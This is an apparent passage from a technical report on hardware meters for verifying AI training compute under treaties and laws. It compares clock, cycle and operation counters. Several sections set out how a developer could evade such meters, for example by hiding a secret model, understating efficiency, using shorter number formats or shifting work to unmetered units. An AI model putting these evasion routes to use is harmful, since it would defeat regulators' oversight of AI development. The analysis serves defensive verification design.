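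Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also suggest excluding data centres with few AI chips from further monitoring, but they warn that developers are getting better at training across several sites. A developer might use several data centres of 5,000 chips each for one run. The bound should therefore count every chip a developer could combine, and a treaty partner determined to cheat might spread those chips across many sites.

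For larger clusters, they describe "compute accounting", which subtracts declared work from a cluster's total chip-hours to show that too few remain for a prohibited run. The operator keeps a register of declared work, which the verifier checks, and metered active time would supply the total. Developers' own records often leave out some of this time. For example, the ledger in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) comes to about 53,000 GPU-hours but excludes tests, discarded runs and retries, which a meter would include.

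A developer can defeat this method by claiming that a run was less efficient than it was. Suppose the owner of the reference cluster declares one model of 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP that took the full 90 days at 20% MFU, which is believable given the published values. In fact the training ran at 40% and finished in 45 days, and the other 45 days went to a secret model trained with the same amount of compute, three times the EU threshold. The declared run would still account for all the chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart discuss having a trusted data centre re-run parts of a declared workload, and timing such a re-run on the same type of chip could reveal that the declared model needed only half the time. However, this requires access to the developer's code, which the meter was meant to make unnecessary.

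However, if the peak throughput and active time are accurate, a developer cannot rearrange the work to bring the bound below the true compute. More efficient software shortens the active time, but only until the chips reach their peak, where the bound equals the operations executed. This is an advantage in an adversarial test, and so is how little the meter discloses. Each chip's total, up to 7.8 million active seconds over the 90 days, fits in 23 bits and shows how heavily the customer used the chip but almost nothing about what ran on it.

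### The clock, the chip count and the peak

Because the bound is a product, a 10% error in any factor changes it by 10%. Its looseness provides some protection against tampering. In the reference cluster, the reading would have to fall by 56% before the bound dropped below the run's true compute. A more efficient developer would need to lower the reading by less.

An operator who can stop or slow the meter's clock can lower the bound. The meter should therefore also count idle seconds, so that the verifier can check whether active and idle time add up to the time elapsed on an independent clock. Firmware that records active seconds as idle would still pass this check, and detecting it would require measuring another quantity, such as energy.

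Readings from the counted chips don't reveal whether other chips were left out. If the operator of the reference cluster hides 2,048 chips, the bound falls by a tenth. The remedy is physical inspection, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could count chips and check their unique identifiers with less than a year's preparation.

An error in the assumed peak affects every chip at once. The number format is the most likely cause, because the chip's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak and an active-time clock does not record which format the chip used. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that when a model trains in 4-bit numbers, its MFU against the 16-bit peak can exceed 100%. A bound based on the 16-bit peak could then fall below the actual compute. Without evidence of the format, the verifier has to use the highest peak the chip offers. For the reference cluster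 at 90% active time, this doubles the bound to 2.84 × 10²⁶. On NVIDIA's newer GB200, where 4-bit arithmetic is in theory four times as fast as 16-bit, the bound would quadruple.

Even for the correct format, a chip can sometimes exceed its published peak. *LLMQ* (2025) measured large matrix multiplications at 103% and 108% of the official figure on two consumer GPUs, but at only about three quarters of it on the L40S, a data-centre model. Using the highest measured speed instead could tighten the bound, but the bound would no longer be guaranteed, because better software could exceed that speed. For example, *Deep Ignorance* takes 794.5 TFLOP/s as the achievable maximum for an H100, which would reduce the reference bound to 1.14 × 10²⁶.

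Counting active clock cycles instead of active seconds would be a safer improvement. Peak throughput is proportional to clock speed, which changes with power and temperature. Pedersen and colleagues recorded an H100 averaging 1.35 billion cycles per second during sustained matrix multiplication, about 74% of the maximum clock speed used to calculate its official peak throughput. A cycle count would lower the bound when the chip slows down like this, and raise it if an operator ran the chip faster than its specification.

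## Counting executed operations and tensor-core cycles

An active-time clock runs at the same rate whether the chip is multiplying matrices or waiting for data, so its bound is often several times too high. A counter on the tensor cores leaves out the waiting. It can be an operation counter, which adds up the arithmetic as the chip carries out each instruction, or a cycle counter, which adds up the clock cycles in which the tensor cores are busy. The verifier can get executed operations from either reading, but must then convert them into model FLOP.

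### How the two counters work

A tensor-core instruction multiplies two small matrices of a fixed shape and adds the product to a third. On the V100, NVIDIA's first GPU with tensor cores, both matrices are 16 by 16. Each of the 256 numbers in the product takes 16 multiplications and 16 additions, so one instruction performs 8,192 operations. An operation counter adds 8,192 to its total each time the chip executes this instruction. The counter must have the right number for every matrix instruction the chip supports, and those instructions change with each generation. The A100's basic instruction covers half as many operations, and later chips accept larger matrices.

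A cycle counter only registers whether a tensor core is busy, and the verifier supplies the rest:

executed operations = active cycles × operations per cycle

On the H100, the constant is 4,096 per streaming multiprocessor in 16-bit arithmetic. The formula assumes a busy tensor core works at its full rate. It also assumes the verifier knows the number format, because the constant doubles for 8-bit numbers.

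AMD's *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics* documents both kinds of counter on the same chips. AMD's matrix units, its equivalent of tensor cores, have one operation counter for each of five formats (two kinds of 16-bit floating point, 32-bit and 64-bit floating point, and 8-bit integers) and a separate counter of busy cycles. The operation counters go up by one for every 512 operations. A meter would also need to count in large units. A chip in the reference cluster running at 45% of its peak executes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a 64-bit register that counted them one at a time would overflow and restart from zero after eleven and a half hours. If it counted in units of 512, it would take eight months to overflow.

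AMD's *System Speed-of-Light* reports the busy cycles as a percentage of total cycles, and notes that some of the company's data-centre GPUs lack the operation counters. The operation counts also include some operations that never take place. A GPU instruction works on many numbers in parallel lanes, which a program can switch off individually. According to AMD's *Pipeline metrics*, the chip counts the full number of operations even when every lane is off.

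Routine monitoring on NVIDIA's GPUs measures tensor-core cycles but doesn't count operations. Operation counts come from Nsight Compute, a profiler for software developers. Pedersen and colleagues used it to count tensor-core operations in each number format.

Counting executed operations requires a developer profiler, which someone has to set up for each job and which slows the job down. The profiler also uses the same hardware as routine monitoring, so NVIDIA advises pausing one while the other runs. Tensor-core cycles can be read continuously with very little overhead. However, on GPUs that have to alternate between counters, frequent readings can return zeros, and a meter that added them up would give too low a total. A purpose-built meter should have its own registers that nothing else can use.

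The designer would also have to specify which cycles count. According to a reply in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the company's GPUs have had three types of tensor-core instruction, all carried out by arithmetic hardware in the same part of the chip. One counter tracks the cycles of that arithmetic for all three types. The newest generation adds a control unit with its own, confusingly similar counter. The two counts are usually close, but the control unit's can be higher because the unit also does other work.

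Ding and colleagues calculate MFU for Google's TPUs from software traces, which list the operations a program ran and when each one started. Traces are useful for comparing systems, but the operator controls the software that produces them, so they have the same weakness as any other self-reported figure.

### Overall FLOP Utilization

The most thorough public test of a cycle counter is a May 2026 paper by Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA. They wanted to find wasted capacity, but a review of several large NVIDIA clusters had found that only about 20% of workloads reported an MFU, leaving 80% of GPU-hours without one. They designed Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU) to work for every job without changes to its code.

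The derivation starts from tensor pipe activity, the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are executing instructions. If a busy tensor core performs its maximum number of operations per cycle, this share equals the operations performed per cycle divided by the most the chip could perform per cycle. To turn this into a rate per second, one has to allow for the clock. A chip's peak throughput assumes the maximum clock speed, and a chip running more slowly gets through fewer cycles each second. Therefore:

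OFU = tensor pipe activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

OFU approximates executed operations per second as a share of peak throughput. It is the share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active, multiplied by the ratio of average to maximum clock speed. For example, if an H100's tensor cores are active in 61% of cycles and its clock averages 1,352 MHz against a maximum of 1,830 MHz, OFU is 0.61 × 0.74, or 45%. Multiplying OFU by peak throughput and elapsed time estimates the number of operations executed.

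OFU is a rate, but the running total of tensor-core cycles behind it, unlike active time, does not grow while the tensor cores are idle. On one job with 256 H100s, a forgotten debugging setting had left the tensor cores idle for most of each training step. Removing it raised OFU by a factor of 2.5, although the arithmetic in each step stayed the same. For the same training, a meter of chip-hours would have recorded far more usage with the setting on than with it off, while a meter of tensor-core cycles would have recorded about the same total.

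### Five sources of error

Pedersen and colleagues examined five reasons OFU might differ from MFU. The first is padding. A GPU divides a large matrix multiplication into tiles of a fixed size. When the matrix doesn't divide evenly, the software pads the last tiles with zeros and the GPU computes them in full. A matrix with 4,100 rows needs 17 tiles of 256 rows, which hold 4,352, so the chip does 6% more work than the multiplication requires. Newer GPUs also group the tiles. With pairs, the 17 tiles become 18 and the overhead rises to 12%.

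The researchers measured this overhead for square matrices in four number formats. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and dimensions that were multiples of 128, it averaged 2–3%, with a maximum of about 9%. With arbitrary dimensions, it averaged about 5%, with a maximum of about 12%. Below 512 rows, it could exceed 50%, but the researchers consider this unimportant because large models rarely use such small matrices in training. Reinforcement learning may be an exception. When a model generates answers one token at a time, the number of rows is roughly the number of answers in progress, so with 40 answers on a 64-row tile, the chip would execute 60% more operations than necessary.

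The second source of error is the number format. Tensor pipe activity doesn't account for format, and OFU as a share of peak is meant to work for every format. To check this, the researchers timed large matrix multiplications on a GB200, a newer NVIDIA GPU, and compared them with the same GPU's speed in TF32, a format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them at lower precision. The multiplications ran 1.78 times as fast in 16-bit numbers, 3.27 times in 8-bit and 6.10 times in 4-bit. The speed-ups calculated from OFU were 1.85, 3.51 and 6.75, which are too high by 4%, 7% and 11%, so the error grows as the numbers get shorter.

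The third and fourth sources both concern the clock. The chip averages tensor pipe activity over each sampling window but reports clock speed, which changes many times a second, only at the instant of sampling. The effect was small, with a 95% confidence interval of under 0.22 percentage points either way for one sample every 30 seconds over 50 minutes. The maximum clock speed is easier to get wrong. The H100's multiprocessors can run at 1,980 MHz, but its tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz in the formats used for training, and using the higher number would lower OFU by about 8%. No public document gives a separate tensor-core clock for the GB200, so the researchers used the general maximum, which reproduced the published peak.

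A purpose-built meter could avoid both clock problems. OFU needs the clock speed only because the monitoring software reports a share of cycles instead of a total. If the meter stored the number of active cycles, the verifier could multiply it by the operations per cycle, and the clock speed wouldn't matter. For the reference chip at 45% OFU, the total over 90 days would be about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ active cycles per multiprocessor, which fits easily in a 64-bit register.

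The last source is arithmetic outside the tensor cores, which OFU does not count and which makes up about 0.2% of the operations in a typical transformer layer.

### The matrix tests

To measure the combined error, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random shape, for five minutes each, in every combination of GPU and format in the table. They knew how many operations each multiplication required, so they could calculate the true utilization from its speed. They compared the true utilization with OFU, both as measured and after correcting for padding.

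| GPU and format | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected | Within 2 points, uncorrected | Within 2 points, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64% | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44% | 99% |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73% | 100% |
| GB200, 16-bit | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65% | 100% |
| GB200, 8-bit | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96% | 100% |
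| GB200, 4-bit | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87% | 95% |

*Errors in percentage points of utilization.*

With the correction, nearly every reading fell within two percentage points of the true value. A verifier could not count on that accuracy, because the correction requires knowing the shape of each matrix and profiling the multiplication with an operation counter. The uncorrected columns are closer to what a meter would deliver in practice. They are still accurate enough to be useful, since an average error of 1.9 points would matter little for a job running at 40%.

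The operation counter was practically exact in these tests. For NVIDIA's main family of matrix programs, the researchers could predict the padded operation count from the tile sizes, and Nsight Compute's count was within 1,000 operations of the prediction in every case they tested. By comparison, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations.

### What r = 0.78 means

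Real training is more complex than back-to-back matrix multiplications, so Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the MFU that the training software reported for 608 jobs on H100s, run by 26 people over two weeks in 2025. The correlation was r = 0.53 across all 608 jobs, and 0.78 after the researchers removed 82 jobs whose software figures were wrong. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 0.78 as the correlation for all 608.

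The researchers had found two errors in the software's figures by examining the jobs where the two measures disagreed most. The first was in the miscounted 288-GPU job mentioned earlier, for which the software reported 54.27% and the counters showed 25.58%. Its mixture-of-experts model compressed its data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the software counted the experts' work as if there were no compression. In the second job, the model combined several kinds of layer, but the software counted them all as one kind and reported 24.51%, while the counters showed 15.56%. After the researchers fixed the formula, the software reported about 18% for later runs of a similar model, within one percentage point of OFU.

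Removing these jobs is defensible, but removing the worst disagreements raises a correlation whatever their cause. Software errors that produced plausible figures would have escaped notice, so some may remain among the 526. Even a perfect counter would not reach r = 1, because some MFU figures may be wrong and because MFU leaves out recomputation, which the counters include. The correlation of 0.78 therefore probably understates how well the counters track executed operations.

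A correlation also ignores scale, so r would not change if every OFU reading were double the true value. A verifier needs to know how much the ratio between the two measures varies from job to job, and the paper's breakdown by job size is more helpful for this. Jobs on 768 or more GPUs had average errors between 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points, at most about 12% of their average MFU. Smaller jobs had much larger errors. On 16 GPUs, the average error was 12.2 points, about half of the jobs' 23.8% average MFU. The larger jobs matter more because a run near a legal threshold needs thousands of chips.

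Correcting the software removed most of the discrepancy in the 288-GPU job, but the counters still read 39% higher than the corrected MFU of 18.45%. Full recomputation together with 4% padding would produce that gap, but the researchers don't identify the cause. They conclude that large disagreements consistently came from errors in the software's formulas, but those errors don't fully explain this one.

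A second deployment, a training run on 6,144 GB200s, produced a higher correlation (r = 0.977) between the average OFU and MFU of 174 jobs. However, these jobs were all part of the same run, so padding and recomputation probably differed little between them. The result shows that the counters reliably follow changes in efficiency within one project, but a verifier would compare different models from different developers.

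### From executed operations to model FLOP

Suppose the reference cluster's OFU averages 0.45 over the 90 days. Multiplying that by the 1.57 × 10²⁶ operations the cluster could perform at peak gives 7.1 × 10²⁵ executed 16-bit operations. The training run needed 6.3 × 10²⁵ model FLOP, so the chips did about 12% more arithmetic than the model required.

Ordinary overheads can account for this. If padding adds 2.5% and steps repeated after crashes add 2%, about 8% remains. Recomputing the whole forward pass would add a third, so recomputing a little under a quarter of it would supply the rest. With padding as the only overhead, the same model's OFU would be about 0.41, and adding full recomputation would raise it to about 0.55.

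Recomputation varies because developers use it only when they run short of memory. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) tested many configurations on up to 256 A100s and found that the fastest generally stored all the activations and saved memory in other ways, such as using smaller batches or splitting the model across more chips. This was possible only because they used FlashAttention, which itself recomputes some intermediate results when computing attention. A run reported as using no recomputation may therefore still include a little.

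Full recomputation is still in use. Pedersen and colleagues describe a model for generating images and video, trained on 256 GB200s, for which the software reported an MFU of 26% while the counters showed 34%. The software had left out the recomputed forward pass. Including it raised the software figure to 33%, close to the counters' figure, but MFU usually excludes recomputation. The original 26% was the better basis for a report under the EU guidelines, while California and New York might ask for the count of executed operations.

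A verifier who knows the number format could use a single conversion factor. Suppose the overhead in large runs lies between 2% (slight padding, no recomputation) and 49% (12% padding and full recomputation). Multiplying the executed operations by 0.81 would then give estimates between 83% and 121% of the true model FLOP, well within the EU's tolerance. For the reference run, the estimate would be 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 9% too low. A single factor cannot keep estimates from active time or chip-hours within that tolerance.

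### Number formats

The calculation above depends on knowing that the cluster used 16-bit arithmetic. A cycle counter counts only the cycles in which the tensor cores were busy, so the same reading could correspond to any of the totals below.

| Format | Operations per cycle, relative to 16-bit | Executed operations at an OFU of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit | 2 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
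| 4-bit, on chips that support it | 4 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |

The same reading is below California's threshold in the first row and above it in the other two. The possible values differ by a factor of four, but the EU's tolerance allows for a factor of less than two.

The run on 6,144 GB200s mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but during debugging the developers sometimes switched to 16-bit only. OFU then went up, while the number of operations per second stayed roughly constant. The rise was correct for NVIDIA's purposes, since the chips were working closer to the limit of the format in use. But a meter that converted cycles to operations with a fixed factor would have reported a false increase in compute, then a false decrease when the developers switched back.

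To compare OFU with MFU on this run, Pedersen and colleagues had to calculate an effective peak from the operations performed in each format:

effective peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak in that format)

If half the operations were 16-bit, with a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, and half were 4-bit, with a peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s, the effective peak would be 4,000 TFLOP/s. A simple average of the two peaks would give 6,250 TFLOP/s, which is too high because the chip spends four times as long on the 16-bit half. The researchers could calculate the effective peak because they had the training software's figures, but a verifier would have to ask the developer for the mix of formats.

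Separate counters for each format would solve the problem in hardware, and AMD's chips come close. An operation counter already gives the right total for each format, so a verifier can simply add the totals. Separate totals also let the verifier apply either legal definition, since the EU counts only floating-point operations and the two states count integer operations as well. But every format needs a counter, and AMD's list for the MI200 and MI300 series has none for 8-bit floating-point numbers, although the company's profiler reports such operations on the MI300 and later chips. On its newest series, AMD combines 4-bit and 6-bit operations in one total, which is a problem only if someone needs to tell them apart.

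Cycle counters can also be split by number format, and NVIDIA's monitoring software already does this to some extent. Two or three registers would be enough if the meter grouped formats by operations per cycle. However, the chip's own labels may not match the format the developer chose. Pedersen and colleagues found that NVIDIA's matrix library may run TF32 multiplications largely on the hardware path for 16-bit numbers. The meter would therefore need to record the rate at which the tensor core worked, regardless of the format specified in the program.

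A meter could also weight each operation by the bit length of its numbers. US export controls do this when they rate chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second (in trillions) by the bit length. The reference chip scores about 15,800 in 16-bit arithmetic (989 × 16) and the same in 8-bit (1,978 × 8). This suits export controls, because a manufacturer cannot change a chip's rating by quoting its peak in a different format.

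When halving the length of the numbers doubles the operations per cycle, the count of operations weighted by bit width stays the same for each cycle, so a plain cycle counter already measures weighted operations. A treaty that set its threshold in weighted operations could therefore use a cycle counter, which is the simpler design. Current laws, however, count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, and a weighted total can't be converted to an unweighted one without knowing the mix of number formats. A weighted threshold would also let developers halve their total by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training, even if the resulting model were just as capable.

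The designer of an operation counter must also decide how to count sparse operations. NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip half of the multiplications when two of every four weights are zero, which doubles the nominal peak. The counter could record all of the multiplications or only the half that the chip carried out. A cycle counter records the shorter time, so it reflects only the work done. The export-control rating and the figures for the reference cluster both use the peak without sparsity. Developers use sparsity mainly to run finished models, but a meter's specification should still state which count it gives.

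### Getting a low reading from an intact meter

Both designs need the same protection for readings as they travel from the counter to the verifier. They differ in how a developer might get a low reading without tampering.

A cycle counter is hard to evade because a tensor core can perform only so many operations per cycle in a given number format. The active cycles therefore set a ceiling on the work done. Faster software, a slower clock or more chips would change how long the run takes but would not remove the cycles it needs. The developer's main ways to lower the count are to use shorter numbers or to move arithmetic to units that the counter doesn't cover. A verifier can guard against the first by always assuming the highest rate the chip supports, but on a GB200 that makes the ceiling four times too high for a 16-bit run.

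An operation counter closes the format loophole by having the chip classify every instruction, so its resistance to evasion depends on how complete that classification is. Operations that use an unlisted instruction, or a format without a counter, would go uncounted. A cycle counter relies on a much simpler busy signal, so there is less to get wrong. However, a verifier can test an operation counter by running matrix multiplications of known size, and the close match that Pedersen and colleagues found suggests that even a small shortfall would be visible. The test would have to cover every instruction and format, including any that only the manufacturer knows about.

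The developer can also accept a correct reading and lie about what it includes. In the earlier example of a secret second model, the owner of the reference cluster declared only 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the full 90 days. If a tensor-core counter shows 7.1 × 10²⁵ executed operations, even full recomputation and 12% padding would raise the declared model's total to only 4.7 × 10²⁵, and the owner would have to explain the remaining 2.4 × 10²⁵.

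Smaller deceptions would still succeed. If the developer's real overhead is 2%, the same reading corresponds to about 6.9 × 10²⁵ model FLOP. By claiming the maximum overhead, the developer could report 4.7 × 10²⁵ and hide 2.2 × 10²⁵, more than twice the EU threshold. The verifier would need evidence of how much the software recomputed. Neither counter can provide it, because a repeated forward pass produces the same instructions as the original.

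## Deciding which execution units the meter covers

A counter on the tensor cores misses any arithmetic that runs elsewhere. Nearly all training arithmetic runs on the tensor cores because they are much faster than anything else in the server, but a developer who wanted a low reading could move some of it to other units. The designer therefore needs a list of every unit that could do the work and a rule for choosing which ones to meter.

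### Where training arithmetic can run

Scalar units are the obvious alternative to the tensor cores. Each streaming multiprocessor on an H100 has 128 scalar units for 32-bit numbers, and each unit can do a multiplication and an addition per cycle, for a total of 256 operations. The multiprocessor's tensor cores can do 4,096 per cycle in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 times as many. The gap in speed is slightly smaller because, as Pedersen and colleagues note, 32-bit work can run at a higher clock speed than 16-bit work on the tensor cores. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists a 32-bit peak of 67 TFLOP/s, which is 6.8% of the tensor cores' 989.

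The scalar hardware also has a packed mode, which handles two 16-bit numbers in the space of one 32-bit number. NVIDIA's H100 whitepaper lists this mode at twice the 32-bit rate, with preliminary figures of 120 and 60 TFLOP/s. Doubling the datasheet's 32-bit rate gives 134 TFLOP/s for the packed mode. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, used mainly for scientific simulation, reaches 34 TFLOP/s.

Special-function units compute exponentials, reciprocals and similar functions. NVIDIA's table of peak rates omits them. In its data-centre GPUs, they usually produce 16 results per cycle in each multiprocessor, which would add only 1/256 of the tensor cores' rate. Each GPU also contains 10 to 40 small processors for management and security, according to Petrie and Aarne. Even if 40 processors each performed two operations per cycle at 2 GHz, they would add only 0.16 TFLOP/s.

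Some arithmetic happens in the network. In servers with eight H100s, the switches that join the GPUs can add up gradients as they pass through. NVIDIA rates this at 3.6 TFLOP/s per server, or 0.45 TFLOP/s per GPU. That equals one addition for every 16-bit number a GPU's links can carry at their full 900 GB/s. Petrie and Aarne describe network adapters that can process data in transit at up to 100 GB/s, which would allow 0.05 TFLOP/s at one addition per 16-bit number.

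The host CPUs can also do any of this work, and some training software already runs the weight update on them to free GPU memory.

| Where the arithmetic runs | Peak per H100, TFLOP/s | Relative to tensor cores | Documented counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores, 16-bit | 989 | 100% | Active cycles, split by format on some GPUs |
| Scalar units, packed 16-bit | 134 | 13.5% | Active cycles |
| Scalar units, 32-bit | 67 | 6.8% | Active cycles |
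| Scalar units, 64-bit | 34 | 3.4% | Active cycles |
| Special-function units | About 4 | 0.4% | None in routine monitoring |
| Management processors | Under 0.2 | Under 0.02% | None in routine monitoring |
| Switches, adding gradients | 0.45 | 0.05% | NVLink bytes, not operations |
| Network adapters, adding gradients | 0.05 | 0.005% | PCIe bytes, not operations |
| Host CPUs | Varies | Varies | The CPU's own counters |

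NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists separate activity readings for the tensor cores and for 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit scalar arithmetic. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, a guide to the same monitoring data, splits tensor-core activity into five groups of number formats. It has no separate entry for 4-bit numbers, and it marks the five readings as shown only if available. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* similarly warns that a listed reading may not work on every GPU. Still, every unit on the H100 with more than 1% of the tensor cores' throughput has some kind of counter, so metering them shouldn't require a new measurement method.

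### What an unmetered path could hide

Suppose the meter covers only the tensor cores. The most that could pass uncounted on another unit is:

uncounted operations = number of chips × peak of the unmetered unit × time

The reference cluster's tensor cores could perform 1.57 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Dividing by the ratio of 16 gives 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations for the 32-bit scalar units, just below the EU threshold. Their faster clock raises the figure to 1.07 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. Packed 16-bit arithmetic would double that to 2.1 × 10²⁵.

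Honest training uses very little of this capacity. The 0.2% of operations that fall outside matrix multiplication would come to about 1.3 × 10²³ in the reference run, a little over 1% of what the 32-bit units could do. The weight update adds even less, because it happens once per step while the matrix multiplications happen for every token. If each update takes 15 operations per weight and each step covers 16 million tokens, the updates in the run would total about 10¹⁹ operations.

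The scalar units are busier than these figures suggest, because they also calculate memory addresses and convert numbers between formats. But the H100 has a dedicated unit for moving data, and NVIDIA says only a few threads are now needed to use the chip's full memory bandwidth. That leaves more scalar capacity free, which someone could use to hide work.

Hiding a whole training run this way would be extremely slow. If the scalar units ran at the same utilization as the tensor cores, the 90-day reference run would take about 1,330 days in 32-bit arithmetic, or more than three and a half years. For a developer who moves only a fraction *f* of the operations, and runs the two kinds of unit in turn:

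slowdown = 1 + 13.8 × *f*

Moving 10% of the work would make the run 2.4 times as long, and moving half would make it 7.9 times as long. Very few developers would accept such a delay to lower the meter's reading.

However, a multiprocessor can issue instructions to its tensor cores and its 32-bit units in parallel. The tensor cores in the reference run work at about 45% of their peak, and the 32-bit units could contribute at most another 6.8% of that peak. If the 32-bit units ran at their own full peak, the developer could move 15% of the operations to them without lengthening the run. If they ran at a more plausible 40% of their peak, the developer could move 6%. Even 6% is optimistic, because both kinds of unit draw on the same memory and power supply, and a chip under heavy load lowers its clock speed.

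The developer could also leave the declared run alone and train a secret model on the scalar units. At 40% of their 32-bit peak, these units would perform 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and reach the EU threshold after about seven months. Packed arithmetic would take half as long in theory, but it keeps its running totals in 16 bits, which causes errors in long sums. *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026), a study of the AI accelerator in Apple's phones and computers, gives an example. If a program adds up 16,000 ones with a 16-bit running total, the total gets stuck near 2,000, because the numbers the format can represent are then too far apart for adding one to change the total. Large models routinely sum thousands of products. Tensor cores can keep these totals in 32 bits, but a developer using packed arithmetic would have to keep moving partial sums into a wider format, which takes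 time.

### A rule for coverage

A simple rule is to meter every unit whose peak throughput, as a share of the tensor cores' peak, exceeds the error already tolerated elsewhere in the meter. Covering a unit that could add only 0.05% to the tensor-core reading is pointless when that reading is already off by much more.

In the tests of Overall FLOP Utilization, that error averaged 1.9 percentage points of utilization for uncorrected readings of 16-bit matrix multiplications on the H100. One point of utilization is 1% of peak throughput, so the error can be compared directly with the unit's share. With the tolerance rounded to 2%, the meter must cover 32-bit, 64-bit and packed 16-bit arithmetic on the scalar units, and can leave out the special-function units, management processors, switches and adapters.

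The designer should apply the tolerance to all the omitted units together, because a developer could use them at the same time. The four omitted here add up to less than 0.5%, or under 8 × 10²³ operations on the reference cluster. Measurement errors may partly cancel out over a long run, but a developer who knows about an unmetered unit will always use it to lower the count. A cautious designer would therefore set the tolerance for gaps below the measurement error.

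Leaving out network processors would be the hardest exclusion to justify if they became more capable. The estimate for the adapters assumes one addition per number, but programmable processors can do more. An adapter would have to perform about 400 operations on every 16-bit number passing through it at full speed to reach 2% of an H100's peak.

Whether host CPUs matter depends on the CPU model. In a server with eight H100s, 2% of the peak is about 160 TFLOP/s. CPUs with ordinary vector units fall far short of that, but some newer server CPUs have matrix units and may reach it. A meter inside the GPU cannot count this arithmetic, although the data would have to cross a metered link to reach the CPU. The verifier could instead require a less powerful CPU or add the CPU's capacity to the estimate as an unmetered allowance.

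A cycle counter is good enough for the scalar units. It can't distinguish a multiply-add, which is two operations, from a single addition, so the verifier should assume that every active cycle performs the maximum. If the 32-bit units were active in 10% of cycles, this assumption would add about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to the reference run's total, or less than 2%. Accepting an overestimate of that size is much simpler than building an operation counter for every scalar instruction.

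Integer arithmetic needs a separate total. The definition in California and New York, read literally, could include even the address calculations that accompany every kernel, although the legislators presumably meant the model's own arithmetic. A separate total would let a regulator settle the question later without changing the chips.

The upper bound from active time needs a small correction for the same reason. It used only the tensor cores' peak, but the scalar units can run at the same time. To be a strict ceiling on executed operations, the bound should use the combined peak of all units that can run in parallel. Adding 32-bit arithmetic raises the 90-day figure for the reference cluster from 1.57 × 10²⁶ to 1.68 × 10²⁶ operations.

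### Other chip layouts

The rule gives different margins on other chips, even from the same company.

| NVIDIA GPU | Tensor-core operations per cycle, 16-bit | Scalar operations per cycle, 32-bit | Scalar share |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1,024 | 128 | 12.5% |
| A100 | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% |
| H100 | 4,096 | 256 | 6.3% |
| GB200 | 8,192 | 256 | 3.1% |

*Operations per cycle are for one streaming multiprocessor.*

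Packed arithmetic is a bigger problem on the A100 than on the H100. A specification table in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Theoretical TFLOPS for FP16, BF16 and TF32 for tensor and non-tensor* lists 78 TFLOP/s for standard 16-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores and 312 TFLOP/s on them. The unmetered share would be 25%, almost twice that of the H100. If the tensor cores of an A100 cluster worked at 45% of peak, the packed path could in principle take over more than half of the operations in a run. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range that is common in training, the rate outside the tensor cores is half as high. A designer who looked only at 32-bit rates would see the same unmetered share on both chips.

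The GB200 shows a weakness in the rule. Its scalar share is half that of the H100, but it has more multiprocessors and a faster clock, so its scalar units can perform 78 TFLOP/s, compared with the H100's 67. A cluster of 20,480 GB200s could execute 1.2 × 10²⁵ scalar operations in 90 days, more than the reference cluster could. If tensor cores keep growing faster than scalar units, the scalar share will eventually fall below 2% while the number of operations the scalar units could hide keeps rising. Because legal thresholds are absolute numbers, the designer should also calculate how many operations the omitted units could perform on the largest cluster likely to use the chip.

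Google's TPUs divide the work among large matrix units, vector units for operations on individual numbers, and, on several generations, sparse units for the lookups in recommender models. Applying the rule requires a peak rate for each. For example, a matrix unit with a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers performs 16,384 multiply-adds per cycle. If the chip also had a vector unit that could do 1,024 per cycle, its rate would be 1/16 of the matrix unit's, as on the H100, so it would need a counter. Google uses "TensorCore" for the whole block, including the vector and scalar units, so a specification based on "tensor-core cycles" would cover different hardware on Google's and Nvidia's chips.

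### Counters for each number format on Apple's Neural Engine

Apple's Neural Engine is a useful example because it has separate counters for different number formats, although it is far too small for frontier training. Bryngelson measured about 12 TFLOP/s on an M1 Max, roughly 1/80 of the reference chip's peak. Bryngelson also recovered the names of 24 hardware counters by reverse-engineering Apple's undocumented software. One counts cycles of 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, and another counts cycles of 8-bit integer arithmetic. The main engine and a separate processing element beside the on-chip memory each have a compute-cycle counter too.

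On the M1, Bryngelson estimates that 8-bit arithmetic runs at twice the 16-bit rate. If *r* is the number of operations per 16-bit cycle:

operations = *r* × (16-bit cycles) + 2*r* × (8-bit cycles)

Suppose a job uses 60 million 16-bit cycles and 40 million 8-bit cycles. A single counter would show 100 million cycles, which could mean anything from 100 million × *r* to 200 million × *r*, depending on the mix of formats. A separate counter for each format removes this ambiguity and gives a total of 140 million × *r*.

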